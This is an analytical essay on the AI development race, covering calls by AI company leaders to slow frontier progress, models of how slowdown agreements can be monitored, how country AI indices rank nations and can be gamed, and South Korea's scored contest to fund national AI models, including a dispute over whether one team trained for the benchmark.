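In 2026, several leaders of AI companies said they wanted the AI race to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange as the starting point for its model.

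On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed an open letter on the subject, and that a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic had just left the industry, accusing them of "gambling with our lives".

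Endorsing a slowdown is easy, and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. A leader has an interest in a slower race, but Altman also supported the call, even though by Karpf's account Anthropic was beating OpenAI "at its own game".

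Google's four releases came soon after Hassabis had backed the September call. They only partly conflict with it, because a cheaper model one point better than the last does little to advance the frontier. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would regulate the frontier itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes one of the proposal's principles as a speed limit. For this limit, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

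AI companies have models more capable than the ones they have released. A developer that cared only about first place would release its best model as soon as it could. But a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, and a rival that sees only the public ranking will underestimate its lead, so holding a model back is not necessarily a sign of restraint.

### Measuring a slowdown

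That hidden lead is a problem for any agreement to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. If either company's capability gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when this risk is low, but self-interest alone can keep them at the pace of safety research when it is high enough. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible, and it matters how quickly each company can see what the other is doing.

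Suppose each company learns of its rival's progress only after a delay *L*. A company that secretly speeds up gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other reacts, where *g* is the pace with safety research as a fraction of full speed. If *g* is one half, a six-month delay gives the cheating company a lead worth three months of work at full speed, and a two-month delay gives it a lead worth one month. In the intermediate range, the agreement holds only if the delay is short enough.

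A public leaderboard provides some of the necessary information, but it usually ranks a model only around the time of its release, after the delay has caused harm. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, who work inside the companies and can see models before release. This would reveal more about capabilities than a leaderboard does, without producing a public ranking.

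Faster information can sometimes make an agreement harder to keep. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, a company that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to wait and stop second. If the companies trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can therefore break an agreement, though improving it further restores the agreement. Monitoring also uses up resources, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) counts as a limit on how long an agreement can last. The same paper cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness it requires can threaten a country's security.

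### Rank or revenue

The code reds at Google in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025 allow a rough comparison. Both companies declared them in response to a popular rival and moved staff, but only OpenAI had a chatbot leaderboard to worry about. The best evidence of a shortened safety review comes from Google, before Arena existed, so commercial rivalry was evidently enough to cause both a code red and a rushed review.

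The people involved mostly attribute the race to commercial pressure. Amodei blames a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and Karpf, who disagrees with him about much else, blames the pursuit of market share and investors' money.

Rankings can still add to that pressure indirectly, because investors and customers act on them. When a company loses first place, its managers also have a simple number to show their staff, and Gemini 3's record rating probably made OpenAI's alarm easier to justify. But the ranking and the user figures moved in the same direction within weeks of each other, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much each contributed.

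Leaderboards therefore most plausibly affect the last stage of a release, when the model is finished and managers can bring the date forward by days or weeks. That could matter for safety, because final testing happens then. Company records showing that managers moved a date after a change in rank, while users and revenue held steady, would be much better evidence than the timing of announcements. No such records have emerged from the three episodes.

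## Country AI indices and how governments respond

A company can check its users and revenue every day, but a government has no comparable figure for its country's strength in AI. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, states often turn to a country AI index to find out how they are doing. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts the many indices into those that cover AI development and adoption, those that cover governance and ethics, and a few that cover both.

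### Four indices

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool measures a country's AI activity, using indicators such as research papers, private investment and new models. The Global AI Index, from the British news company Tortoise Media, measures similar things but combines national totals with figures adjusted for population and economic size, according to SecurityInformed. Oxford Insights, a British research firm, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. According to Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026), the index used to measure how governments use AI in public services, and now measures how well placed they are to use AI for the public's long-term benefit.

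The fourth is the AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). IMF head Kristalina Georgieva says it covers infrastructure, workers' skills, the spread of AI through the economy, and regulation and ethics.

The indices disagree about Singapore and China:

| Index | Countries | Indicators | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2025 edition | 36 | 42, since trimmed | 10th in the previous edition | 2nd |
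| Tortoise, 2025 edition | 83 in 2024 | 122 in 2024 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 edition | 195 | 69 | 7th | 6th |
| IMF, as described in January 2026 | 174 | 29 | Top three | Below the leaders |

The Tortoise rankings come from Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*, and the Oxford rankings come from Cruz's *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (2025). The other two leaders in the IMF's index are the United States and Denmark. Denmark was not in Stanford's top ten for 2023.

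Much of the disagreement is about country size. Stanford's main ranking mostly adds up totals, which favours large countries. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) also adjusts the 2023 figures for population. With that adjustment, Luxembourg came first, Singapore rose from tenth to second and the United States fell to third. Georgieva said that China has "very potent capabilities" but is too big to rank high in the IMF's index, presumably because a national average includes its poorer regions as well as Beijing and Shenzhen.

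A publisher can also reverse the usual order by measuring something else. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, a trade-press opinion piece, sets out to rank countries by how widely AI is used in places like factories, ports and hospitals. It puts China first and the United States tenth.

### How weights decide the order

Stanford explains its calculation in more detail than most publishers. It first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

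scaled score = 100 × (country's figure − lowest figure) / (highest figure − lowest figure)

It then groups the indicators into pillars, such as research or infrastructure, and takes a weighted average within each one. A country's total is the weighted average of its pillar scores:

V = (W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

Here each *p* is a pillar score and each *W* is that pillar's weight, from 0 to 10. Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the medians. Visitors to the website can change the weights with sliders.

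Suppose three invented countries have the following scores:

| Country | Research | Computing | Policy | Total with equal weights | Total if policy counts half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 60 | 54 | 30 | 48 (3rd) | 51.6 (1st) |
| Midland | 48 | 45 | 54 | 49 (2nd) | 48 (2nd) |
| Southland | 36 | 36 | 78 | 50 (1st) | 44.4 (3rd) |

Northland has the best researchers and computers, while Southland has the most active government. Southland leads when all pillars have equal weight. If policy counts half as much as each of the other pillars, the order reverses, though nothing has changed in any of the three countries. Both sets of weights are valid, since the choice depends on what the reader wants to know.

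Real countries' scores are often just as close. In Stanford's ranking for 2023, the United Arab Emirates was fifth with 22.72 points and France sixth with 22.54. Only nine points separated the United Kingdom in third place from Singapore in tenth. Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in the weights can greatly change the ranks of countries in the middle and lower parts of the table. The top two places are much less likely to change, because the United States led China by 30 points and China led the United Kingdom by 13.

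Revisions can also move countries. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, describe an updated edition with data for 2024 and a "streamlined indicator set". It also changed the results for 2023:

| Country | 2023 rank, as first published | 2023 rank, as revised | 2024 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4th | 7th | 3rd |
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 6th | 5th |

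Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025), the source of the revised ranks, reports that India climbed four places in a year and Britain gained one. That is correct within the new edition, but between the two editions as Stanford published them, India gained one place and Britain lost two.

India's score fell from 25.54 in the first edition to 21.59 in the second. The revised method makes the two scores hard to compare, so the drop does not show that India got worse. The World Bank's Doing Business index had the same problem, and most of India's celebrated jump in that index disappeared once analysts held the method constant.

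### Borrowed data

Some of these indices contain little about AI. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, traced the data behind seven indices. Four were established measures of competitiveness, innovation, talent and human capital, which their publishers had begun to present as guides to the AI age. The other three were new AI rankings: the Oxford and Tortoise indices, and a ranking of cities from the consulting firm Oliver Wyman.

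Three of the Oxford index's 42 indicators at the time were specific to AI: whether a country had an AI strategy, how many AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion it had, and how many AI research papers it produced. The index took all its data from existing sources, with 26 per cent from United Nations bodies and 12 per cent from the World Economic Forum. The index for cities had no AI-specific indicators, and one of its sources was Doing Business. Tortoise's index, by contrast, took 72 per cent of its data from companies, including LinkedIn and the software site GitHub, and could count things like AI engineers.

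Erkkilä argues that an index takes on the ideas behind its data. An index built from measures of competitiveness will favour countries that already do well on those measures, and its advice to the others will be to attract talent, open up their data and support innovative companies. It will barely cover bias, accountability or whether AI needs stricter regulation. In 2020 Oxford Insights tried out a separate ranking of 34 countries on responsible use of AI. The United States and Britain, which were near the top of the main index, did poorly. Oxford Insights left responsible use out of the 2021 edition and promised to return to it as a separate project.

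An innocent explanation for this is that, according to Oxford Insights, many of the values involved are hard to quantify and worldwide data are scarce. Stanford's tool is far more specific to AI but has the same problem. Its team considered education and responsible AI important but gave both pillars lower weights because the data covered too few countries. A government that follows such weights will neglect whatever is hardest to measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

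Erkkilä's study examines what the indices contain and how their publishers describe AI. It does not track government decisions, so it shows which policies raise a country's ranking but not whether any government adopted them for that reason. General measures are not necessarily a mistake, since a country with slow internet and few science graduates is probably less ready for AI. The Oxford index has also changed a lot since the study, and its six pillars now include governance and resilience.

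Some indices measure computing power using the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which omits most of the largest AI clusters. Stanford's 2024 edition used the number of a country's machines on the list and their combined speed. Tortoise also used the TOP500, according to Erkkilä, and UCLA's *Data Critique* names it among the sources of the 2024 Oxford index. Chinese centres had largely stopped submitting their machines, so China lost points for not disclosing them. Its LineShine supercomputer, which entered the TOP500 in June 2026, could regain some of those points in the next edition of any index that still uses the list, although listing the machine does not add to China's computing power.

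Chatham House also found weaknesses in the LinkedIn data that Tortoise and Stanford both rely on. People describe their own skills on LinkedIn, some exaggerate, and the site is more popular in some countries than in others. An early Oxford index gave equal weight to ten indicators, so having an AI strategy counted as much as the share of the population using the internet.

### India's objection at Davos

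On 20 January 2026, during a panel on AI and power at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Georgieva sorted countries into "those who make it happen, those who watch it happen" and those who wonder what is going on, according to Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026), which includes a transcript. Four years earlier, investigators had criticised her role in raising China's score in another country ranking, the World Bank's Doing Business. She disputed the criticism.

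India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, insisted on the same panel that India belonged in the first group. ThePrint's *Ashwini Vaishnaw rejects IMF Managing Director's suggestion India is a 2nd tier* (2026) attributes the suggestion of a second tier to Georgieva. In her opening remarks, however, Georgieva named India and Saudi Arabia among the emerging economies "in the higher spectrum" of the index and credited India's bet on information technology.

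Vaishnaw responded to the ranking by citing another, saying that Stanford placed India third in the world for AI penetration, preparedness and talent. *'India Clearly In First Group Of AI Powers'* (Kanchwala, 2026) also reports that he relied on Stanford. India did place third overall in Stanford's Vibrancy Tool, but that tool mainly measures how much AI activity a country has. The two rankings could both be right, because India has so many programmers and researchers that it can have a lot of AI activity while much of its population and economy remains poorly prepared for AI. In the same Stanford edition, India fell five places on policy and governance.

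He also argued, without relying on rank, that India works on every layer of AI, from energy and chips to applications, and that most of the economic return comes from using modest models widely. He estimated that models with 20 or 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can do 95 per cent of the work. Saudi Arabia's investment minister, Khalid Al-Falih, likewise claimed that his country belonged in the first group, pointing to its data centres and an Arabic language model.

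India's government published an account of Vaishnaw's remarks, Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026), whose title states the minister's side of the argument. The following month, the government's Press Information Bureau listed India's high rankings for AI skills and hiring, some of them from Stanford's annual AI report, under the heading "Key National Indicators".

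Governments, like American business schools, can choose among several rankings. A minister who dislikes one result can usually find a better one in another ranking, which should weaken the pressure from any single index. It also means the public will mostly hear about the favorable results.

### Sudden climbs

Several countries rose sharply in the 2025 Oxford index. Kazakhstan rose 16 places to 60th. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributes this to stronger policies, digital infrastructure and wider use of AI in government. Egypt rose 14 places to 51st and ranked first in Africa, according to Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness*. The Philippines rose seven places to 49th.

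These countries may well have improved, but the index changed in the same year. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, it went from 40 indicators in three pillars to 69 in six, and from 188 countries to 195. A change in a country's rank could therefore reflect its government's actions, Oxford Insights' new method, or both. To separate the two, someone would have to recalculate the 2024 ranks using the new method, as Sandefur and Wadhwa did for Doing Business.

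Scores in this part of the table are also close together. Egypt's score rose only 1.9 points, from 55.6 to 57.5, in the year it gained 14 places. The Philippines, two places higher, scored 57.76.

Some governments go further and make a rank their goal. South Korea wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Chatham House says that for many states, rising in the rankings has become "a matter of policy". It is hard to tell how typical this is, because governments that ignore an index do not issue statements about it, and those that comment usually have good news or a grievance.

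### Cheap points and expensive ones

A government that wants to raise its rank quickly will look for indicators it can change by itself. The obvious one is publishing a national AI strategy, which takes some officials a few months and has counted in both the Oxford and Stanford indices. The Stanford index also counts AI laws passed and mentions of AI in legislative proceedings. Britain had the most mentions in 2023, so parliamentary debate alone was raising its score.

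Computing power, researchers and successful companies take much longer to develop. A leading supercomputer can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a government can't train a generation of experienced engineers before next year's index.

| Indicator | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | A ministry | Months |
| Mentions of AI in parliament | Legislators | Days |
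| AI laws | A legislative majority | Months to years |
| Supercomputers | Government or companies with large budgets | Years |
| Leading AI models | A few well-funded companies or laboratories | Years |
| Migration of skilled workers | Employers and the workers themselves | Years |

Under Stanford's scaling, a country with little private AI investment may raise an indicator score far more by publishing a national AI strategy than by doubling that investment. In 2023 private investment in AI came to $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest figure was close to zero, China scored about 12 out of 100 on the investment indicator, and a smaller country that doubled its investment from $1 billion to $2 billion would have gone from 1.5 to 3. If the strategy indicator is a simple yes or no, publishing a first strategy would take a country from 0 to 100. A country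 can make this gain only once, and the effect on its total score depends on the weights. The gain only brings it level on the strategy indicator with countries that already have one, but the extra points could still lift it past any that were narrowly ahead overall.

A strong policy score can raise a country's ranking, but only so far. Egypt scored a perfect 100 for policy capacity, the same as Britain, Australia and Serbia, and still ranked 51st overall. Oxford may not weight the six pillars equally. If it did, Egypt would have averaged 49 on the other five, and a country with those five scores and nothing for policy would total about 41. Good policy scores would then be worth up to 17 points, enough to overtake many poorer countries but not to reach China, which had 75.55. The Philippines also did best on policy capacity, with 84.5, and Cruz reports that it scored low for infrastructure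 and resilience.

An indicator can be useful even if it is easy to satisfy. A strategy can help ministries coordinate their spending, and a country may need a plan before it can sensibly buy computers. Publishing a strategy is gaming only if the government then does little with it. An index that records only whether a strategy exists gives both cases the same score. Doing Business similarly recorded shorter legal procedures that local officials went on to ignore.

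Stanford's treatment of missing data can also tempt governments to withhold weak figures. When a figure is missing, the tool gives the country the median for that indicator, so a country whose true figure is below the median scores better if nobody reports it. Governments have limited scope to exploit this, because most of Stanford's data come from companies and research groups.

These opportunities for gaming do not prove that any government has gamed an index. Erkkilä and Chatham House criticize what publishers count and how they count it, rather than governments manipulating the results. The evidence is therefore much weaker than for the law schools that reported false test scores or the World Bank staff who altered countries' data.

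### Americans, Chinese and the race

Tortoise presented its index as a guide to a race from the start. The first edition ranked 54 countries in 2019. The South China Morning Post's *Second-place China to overtake the US in global AI race* reported it with the forecast that China would take the lead in five to ten years if both countries kept growing at the same pace. The United States was still first in 2025, six years later. SecurityInformed announced that the 2024 edition would reveal which countries were "pioneering the global AI race, and why".

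Stanford's figures suggest that the American lead is growing. The United States scored 70.06 to China's 40.17 in the 2024 edition. In the next edition, it scored 78.6 to China's 36.95, according to NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China*, though the change in indicators may explain some of the wider gap. But Stanford's annual AI report for 2026 says that American and Chinese models have repeatedly traded the lead since early 2025, according to a Fudan University summary that stresses how far the gap has narrowed.

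These findings are compatible, since one adds up a whole country's activity and the other compares the best models. It does mean that people can choose a number to suit their argument:

| Measure, 2023 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 61 | 15 |
| Private investment in AI | $67.22 billion | $7.76 billion |
| AI patents granted | About a third of China's number | Nearly three times the American number |

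An American official who wants more research funding can cite patents or the shrinking gap between the best American and Chinese models, while one who wants to show that current policy is working can cite investment. A Chinese official can cite investment to ask for more funding, and patents or the shrinking gap to defend current policy. None of these figures measures how much either country would lose by coming second, which anyone arguing for racing needs to show.

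The race also influences the rankings. Fattorini and colleagues introduce their comparison of the two countries by noting that commentators and policymakers were already talking about a geopolitical race. One of their examples is the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that subsidises chip factories. Stanford's comparison came two years later, so it can't have started that debate, though it did provide better numbers. Both governments also have their own intelligence about each other's chips and laboratories, so they probably learn little from a public index. It matters more to voters and journalists, who have few other ways to compare the countries. The Doing Business research gives some support for this, since Indians who heard that China ranked high cared more about their own country's rank.

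Chatham House warns that talk of a race could lead states to skip ethical safeguards when they think they urgently need an advantage, or to treat ethics as a means of winning. The warning is plausible, but it is not evidence that this has happened. Blaming an index for such a decision would require showing that officials were responding to their country's rank rather than to the rival itself.

### Citing a rank and acting on it

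In most of the cases described above, governments used rankings as justification. India's minister used Stanford's ranking to defend the country's status, and the Press Information Bureau used such rankings to advertise success. Both cited an existing result, and neither case shows that India would have acted differently without it.

Evidence that an AI index had influenced a government would look more like India's earlier campaign to raise its Doing Business ranking, when the government's reform plan closely followed the World Bank's indicators. A government acting on an AI index would match its plans to the index's indicators and would probably neglect useful things the index leaves out.

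National strategies are the most likely place to find governments responding to rankings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds in its policy chapter that emerging economies adopted more than half of the new AI strategies of 2024. Tashkent Times (2025) names Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Uzbekistan and Zambia among the countries that formalised their plans that year. Rankings could explain this pattern, because a strategy is one of the few indicators these countries can change quickly. But by 2024 the spread of chatbots had given every government a reason to think about AI, so the same pattern would be expected even if rankings had no effect.

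Large investments are harder to attribute to an index. Saudi Arabia announced a $100 billion AI programme, while India had pledged $1.25 billion, according to Daily Excelsior, yet India ranks third in Stanford's tool. A government that cared only about its rank could find cheaper ways to improve it than spending $100 billion.

India's own spending does not follow the indicators closely either. Its shared computing scheme offers 38,000 graphics processors at what the government says is a third of the cost elsewhere, which could greatly help start-ups and universities. But processors don't raise a country's TOP500 count unless someone enters them in the list, so a government trying to raise that indicator would have bought one big supercomputer instead.

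## South Korea's plan to become a top-three AI power

South Korea wants to become one of the top three AI powers and is funding a contest to build Korean AI models. In the latest round, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index accounted for a quarter of the marks. This makes it possible to trace how the country's target rank affects which companies receive public money.

### Third place by which measure?

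President Yoon Suk Yeol set the goal in 2024. Lee Jae-myung, who won the presidency in June 2025, kept it and promised to raise 100 trillion won (about $75 billion) of public and private investment in AI.

Country AI indices give limited support to the idea that Korea is already a top-three AI power. India is third in Stanford's latest edition and Singapore is third in Tortoise's. Officials have pointed to rankings of models instead. In August 2026 Ryu Je-myung, a vice-minister of science, said that Korean models were catching up with the best and that this strengthened the country's position as "one of the world's three leading AI powers" (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The science ministry's evidence was that Epoch AI had listed all four models in the contest as notable and that all four had scored at least 31 on the Intelligence Index. One of them,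 Motif 3, scored 47, which put it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China.

So a country can claim third place with a model ranked tenth, as long as American and Chinese companies made the nine models above it. At the same briefing, the ministry announced that it was dropping Motif from the contest.

### Chips for the winners

The contest began in June 2025 with five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. Each had to train a general-purpose model from scratch that reached at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Wikitree (2026) puts the project's cost at 530 billion won, or about $400 million.

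Teams compete mainly for computing power. Each of the three remaining teams gets to use about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. A ministry official put the cost of renting these processors for six months at 40 billion won per team, according to 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

In October 2026 the government announced a second programme, to build a "frontier" model. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, puts the budget at 4.7 trillion won, about nine times the cost of the first project. Of this, 3.9 trillion is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion is for training data. The state will invest the money as equity, and the companies it chooses must match it with private funds.

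### Who trained the encoder?

Days before the first elimination, a dispute broke out over whether the teams had built their own models. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean company, alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu, because some of the two models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) looked nearly identical. Upstage showed its training records to outside experts at a public session, and the accuser apologised.

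The complaint against Naver Cloud was harder to dismiss. Naver's model used an encoder to turn pictures into numbers a language model can use, and the encoder's weights came from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged this but said it had chosen a widely used part for compatibility and had built the core of the model itself.

On 15 January 2026, the ministry eliminated two teams instead of the one it had planned to drop. LG came first overall. Naver Cloud failed the project's "sovereignty" requirement because of the encoder weights, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Venture Square's *Naver and NCsoft were eliminated in the first round* reports that NC AI was eliminated because of its combined score from benchmarks, experts and users.

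An ordinary leaderboard would not have penalized Naver's encoder, since it scores what a model can do regardless of who trained the parts. Reusing a good foreign component is probably one of the easiest ways to raise a score, and for many customers it is also sensible engineering. But it does little to show that Korea could manage if the foreign supply stopped, and the project existed to make sure it could. The rule therefore blocked one way for teams to score well without building the ability the state was paying for. It also meant that teams had to use computing power to remake parts they could have downloaded.

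The ministry then invited applications for a replacement team. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao said they were not considering applying, according to The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff, became the replacement team.

### How the marks fell in August

The second round allotted 40 marks to benchmarks, 35 to the judgment of ten experts and 25 to user tests. The Intelligence Index accounted for 25 of the benchmark marks, and a test by a Korean state agency for the other 15. Ten of the user marks came from 185 members of the public, whom the ministry had picked at random from about 1,400 applicants and checked for conflicts of interest.

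Motif came last and filed an objection. It asked for the detailed marks and an explanation of how the model with the best benchmark score could finish last, though it said it did not want to overturn the result. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif also asked whether the user tests had hidden the companies' names, because showing them could hurt a little-known start-up.

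That evening the ministry published the scores. Motif had the highest mark for the Intelligence Index, 11.9 out of 25, and the lowest for everything else, including the Korean agency's benchmark. The index tests models only in English.

Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about 4 marks. That is simply what happens when a score out of 100 becomes a mark out of 25. But no model came near 100, so an item worth 25 marks could separate the teams by only 4. The ministry could instead have given the best score all 25 marks and scaled the others to match, as U.S. News does with its top law school. The last column shows the approximate result:

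| Team | Intelligence Index | Actual total | Total if the best index score had earned 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Motif | 47 | 65.8 | 78.9 |

With the same weights and the same tests, the ministry would have dropped LG, which had won the first round, and kept Motif.

Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, defends the smaller gap in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026), a column on Motif's objection. Nobody knows exactly what a given difference on the index means in practice, so he thinks a cautious conversion is better than one that magnifies the difference. His argument is fair, but it would have been more convincing before the scores came in.

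LG's results show how much a team's ranking depends on the choice of test. In January, LG had the highest benchmark score of any team, 33.6 out of 40. In August, it ranked last of the four on the Intelligence Index, according to iNews24 (2026).

### Did the teams train for the test?

In July 2026, around the time of a machine-learning conference in Seoul, an American company called AfterQuery approached teams in the contest. It sells training data and methods, which it told them could raise scores on particular benchmarks, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*.

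AfterQuery later described itself on LinkedIn as the "sole data partner" for Motif 3 and advertised the model's results on four benchmarks. Two of them were part of the Intelligence Index at the time, and a third had been earlier (서, 2026, *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"*). Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, denied that the company had bought the data to raise its score. He said that a useful model needs data on many kinds of task because it has to carry them out, and that the score goes up because the model gets better.

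The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and left the marks unchanged after the company reported no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting (fitting a model so closely to a test that the gains don't carry over). This clears Motif of the crudest kind of cheating, but it doesn't settle whether the data improved the model generally, because Artificial Analysis sees a model's answers and not its training. *독파모 '벤치맥싱' 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트"* (김, 2026) reports that the company also would not say whether it had ever caught a model overfitting, or what it would do if it did.

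One would expect a high score on one test and low marks on several others from gaming, but also from a small research company with a strong English-language model and no experience of running a consumer service. Motif's results on private tasks would help to distinguish between these explanations. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis raised the weight of private tests in the index from 20 to 40 per cent. Its co-founder George Cameron said the change had nothing to do with Motif (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*).

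Whatever Motif did, the contest gave a data seller a reason to visit Seoul and offer higher benchmark scores to companies whose public funding partly depended on them. This is closer to direct evidence of a ranking's effect than most of what is known about American developers. However, the effect came from the marks the ministry attached to the index, which had been public for years without deciding who received Korean state money.

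### Did the target speed up spending?

South Korea would very likely have paid for a national model without a top-three slogan. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August 2026 that the contest's evaluation system was a year and a half old, so officials must have been designing it in early 2025, before the current president took office. Officials said they wanted independence from foreign suppliers, which does not require any particular rank.

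The timing of the frontier programme also suggests that the slogan was not the motive. In August the ministry said that Korea was already one of the top three. A government that cared only about the rank could have stopped there, but in October it proposed spending nine times as much. Bae said this was because AI had advanced faster than expected, particularly with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Korea needed a stronger model to deal with cybersecurity threats. In *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026), Ryu said that giving each team 1,000 processors would never close the gap, and that companies and experts agreed on concentrating resources.

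The 95 per cent goal probably did more to raise spending than the top-three goal. It rises whenever a foreign company releases a better model. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the version of the index that the contest had used, and 95 per cent of that is 58, though index points are only a rough guide to relative performance. Upstage, the best of the surviving teams on this measure, scored 37. Ryu has since said that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies is unrealistic. The new aim is to come close to China's best open models, and that target will also rise as they improve.

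That resembles racing. The teams had reason to hurry, with cuts about every seven months, but there is no evidence that any team skipped safety work to meet a deadline.

### What the money might have done instead

Chips take up 83 per cent of the frontier budget and data the rest. At the rent the ministry estimates, 4.7 trillion won would give more than 100 teams 1,000 B200s each for six months, which would support a great deal of university research or many smaller models for particular industries. But the government has not said that it is cutting either to pay for the frontier model, so the case that investment is being distorted is incomplete.

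The contest itself favoured adoption. Before the second round, the ministry raised the marks experts could award for usability from 10 to 15 and set aside 25 for user tests. It now wants the existing models to specialise in industrial and public uses. Safety was not one of the three main scoring categories, although the ministry did praise LG's model for reliability and risk management.

Experts have complained more about duplication. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University argues that if the frontier programme succeeds, companies and public bodies will use its model and ignore the winners of the first contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University warns against paying for the same datasets twice, and notes that the first project was also originally meant to produce a frontier model.

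Both programmes are due to reach a decision in February 2027. The three remaining teams are in the third stage, and the ministry expects to name two finalists that month. According to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, the ministry planned to invite applications for the frontier money in December 2026, once the National Assembly had passed the budget, and to choose the recipients in February.

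### The case for a scored contest

If officials picked companies by their own judgment instead of holding a scored contest, they would probably favour Korea's large conglomerates. Under the published rules, an unknown start-up could enter late, beat LG and SK Telecom on an outside test, and force the ministry to explain publicly why the start-up had lost. The ministry says the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand.

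Lee Seung-hyun also thinks the ministry gave the index about the right weight. If the ministry had chosen the winner by the index alone, he argues, every team would have worked only on its index score, and hundreds of billions of won would have gone into raising Korea's place on a private San Francisco company's leaderboard. At 25 marks, the index was a check on the other judgments but did not override them. He is less happy with the expert evaluation, because ten people's written opinions decided 35 marks and nobody could easily reproduce their reasoning. He would replace impressions of usability with measured success rates on set tasks.

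The rules were also less fixed than this defence suggests. The ministry dropped two teams when it had planned to drop one, added a new one, and published the full marks only after Motif objected. For the third stage, it intends to consult the three teams and adjust the criteria as the technology changes. Changing the criteria makes it harder to train for the test months in advance, but it also restores some of the discretion that a contest is supposed to remove. Consulting the teams gives them a say in how the ministry judges them, and some have already asked it to put less weight on benchmarks, where all three did worse than Motif.

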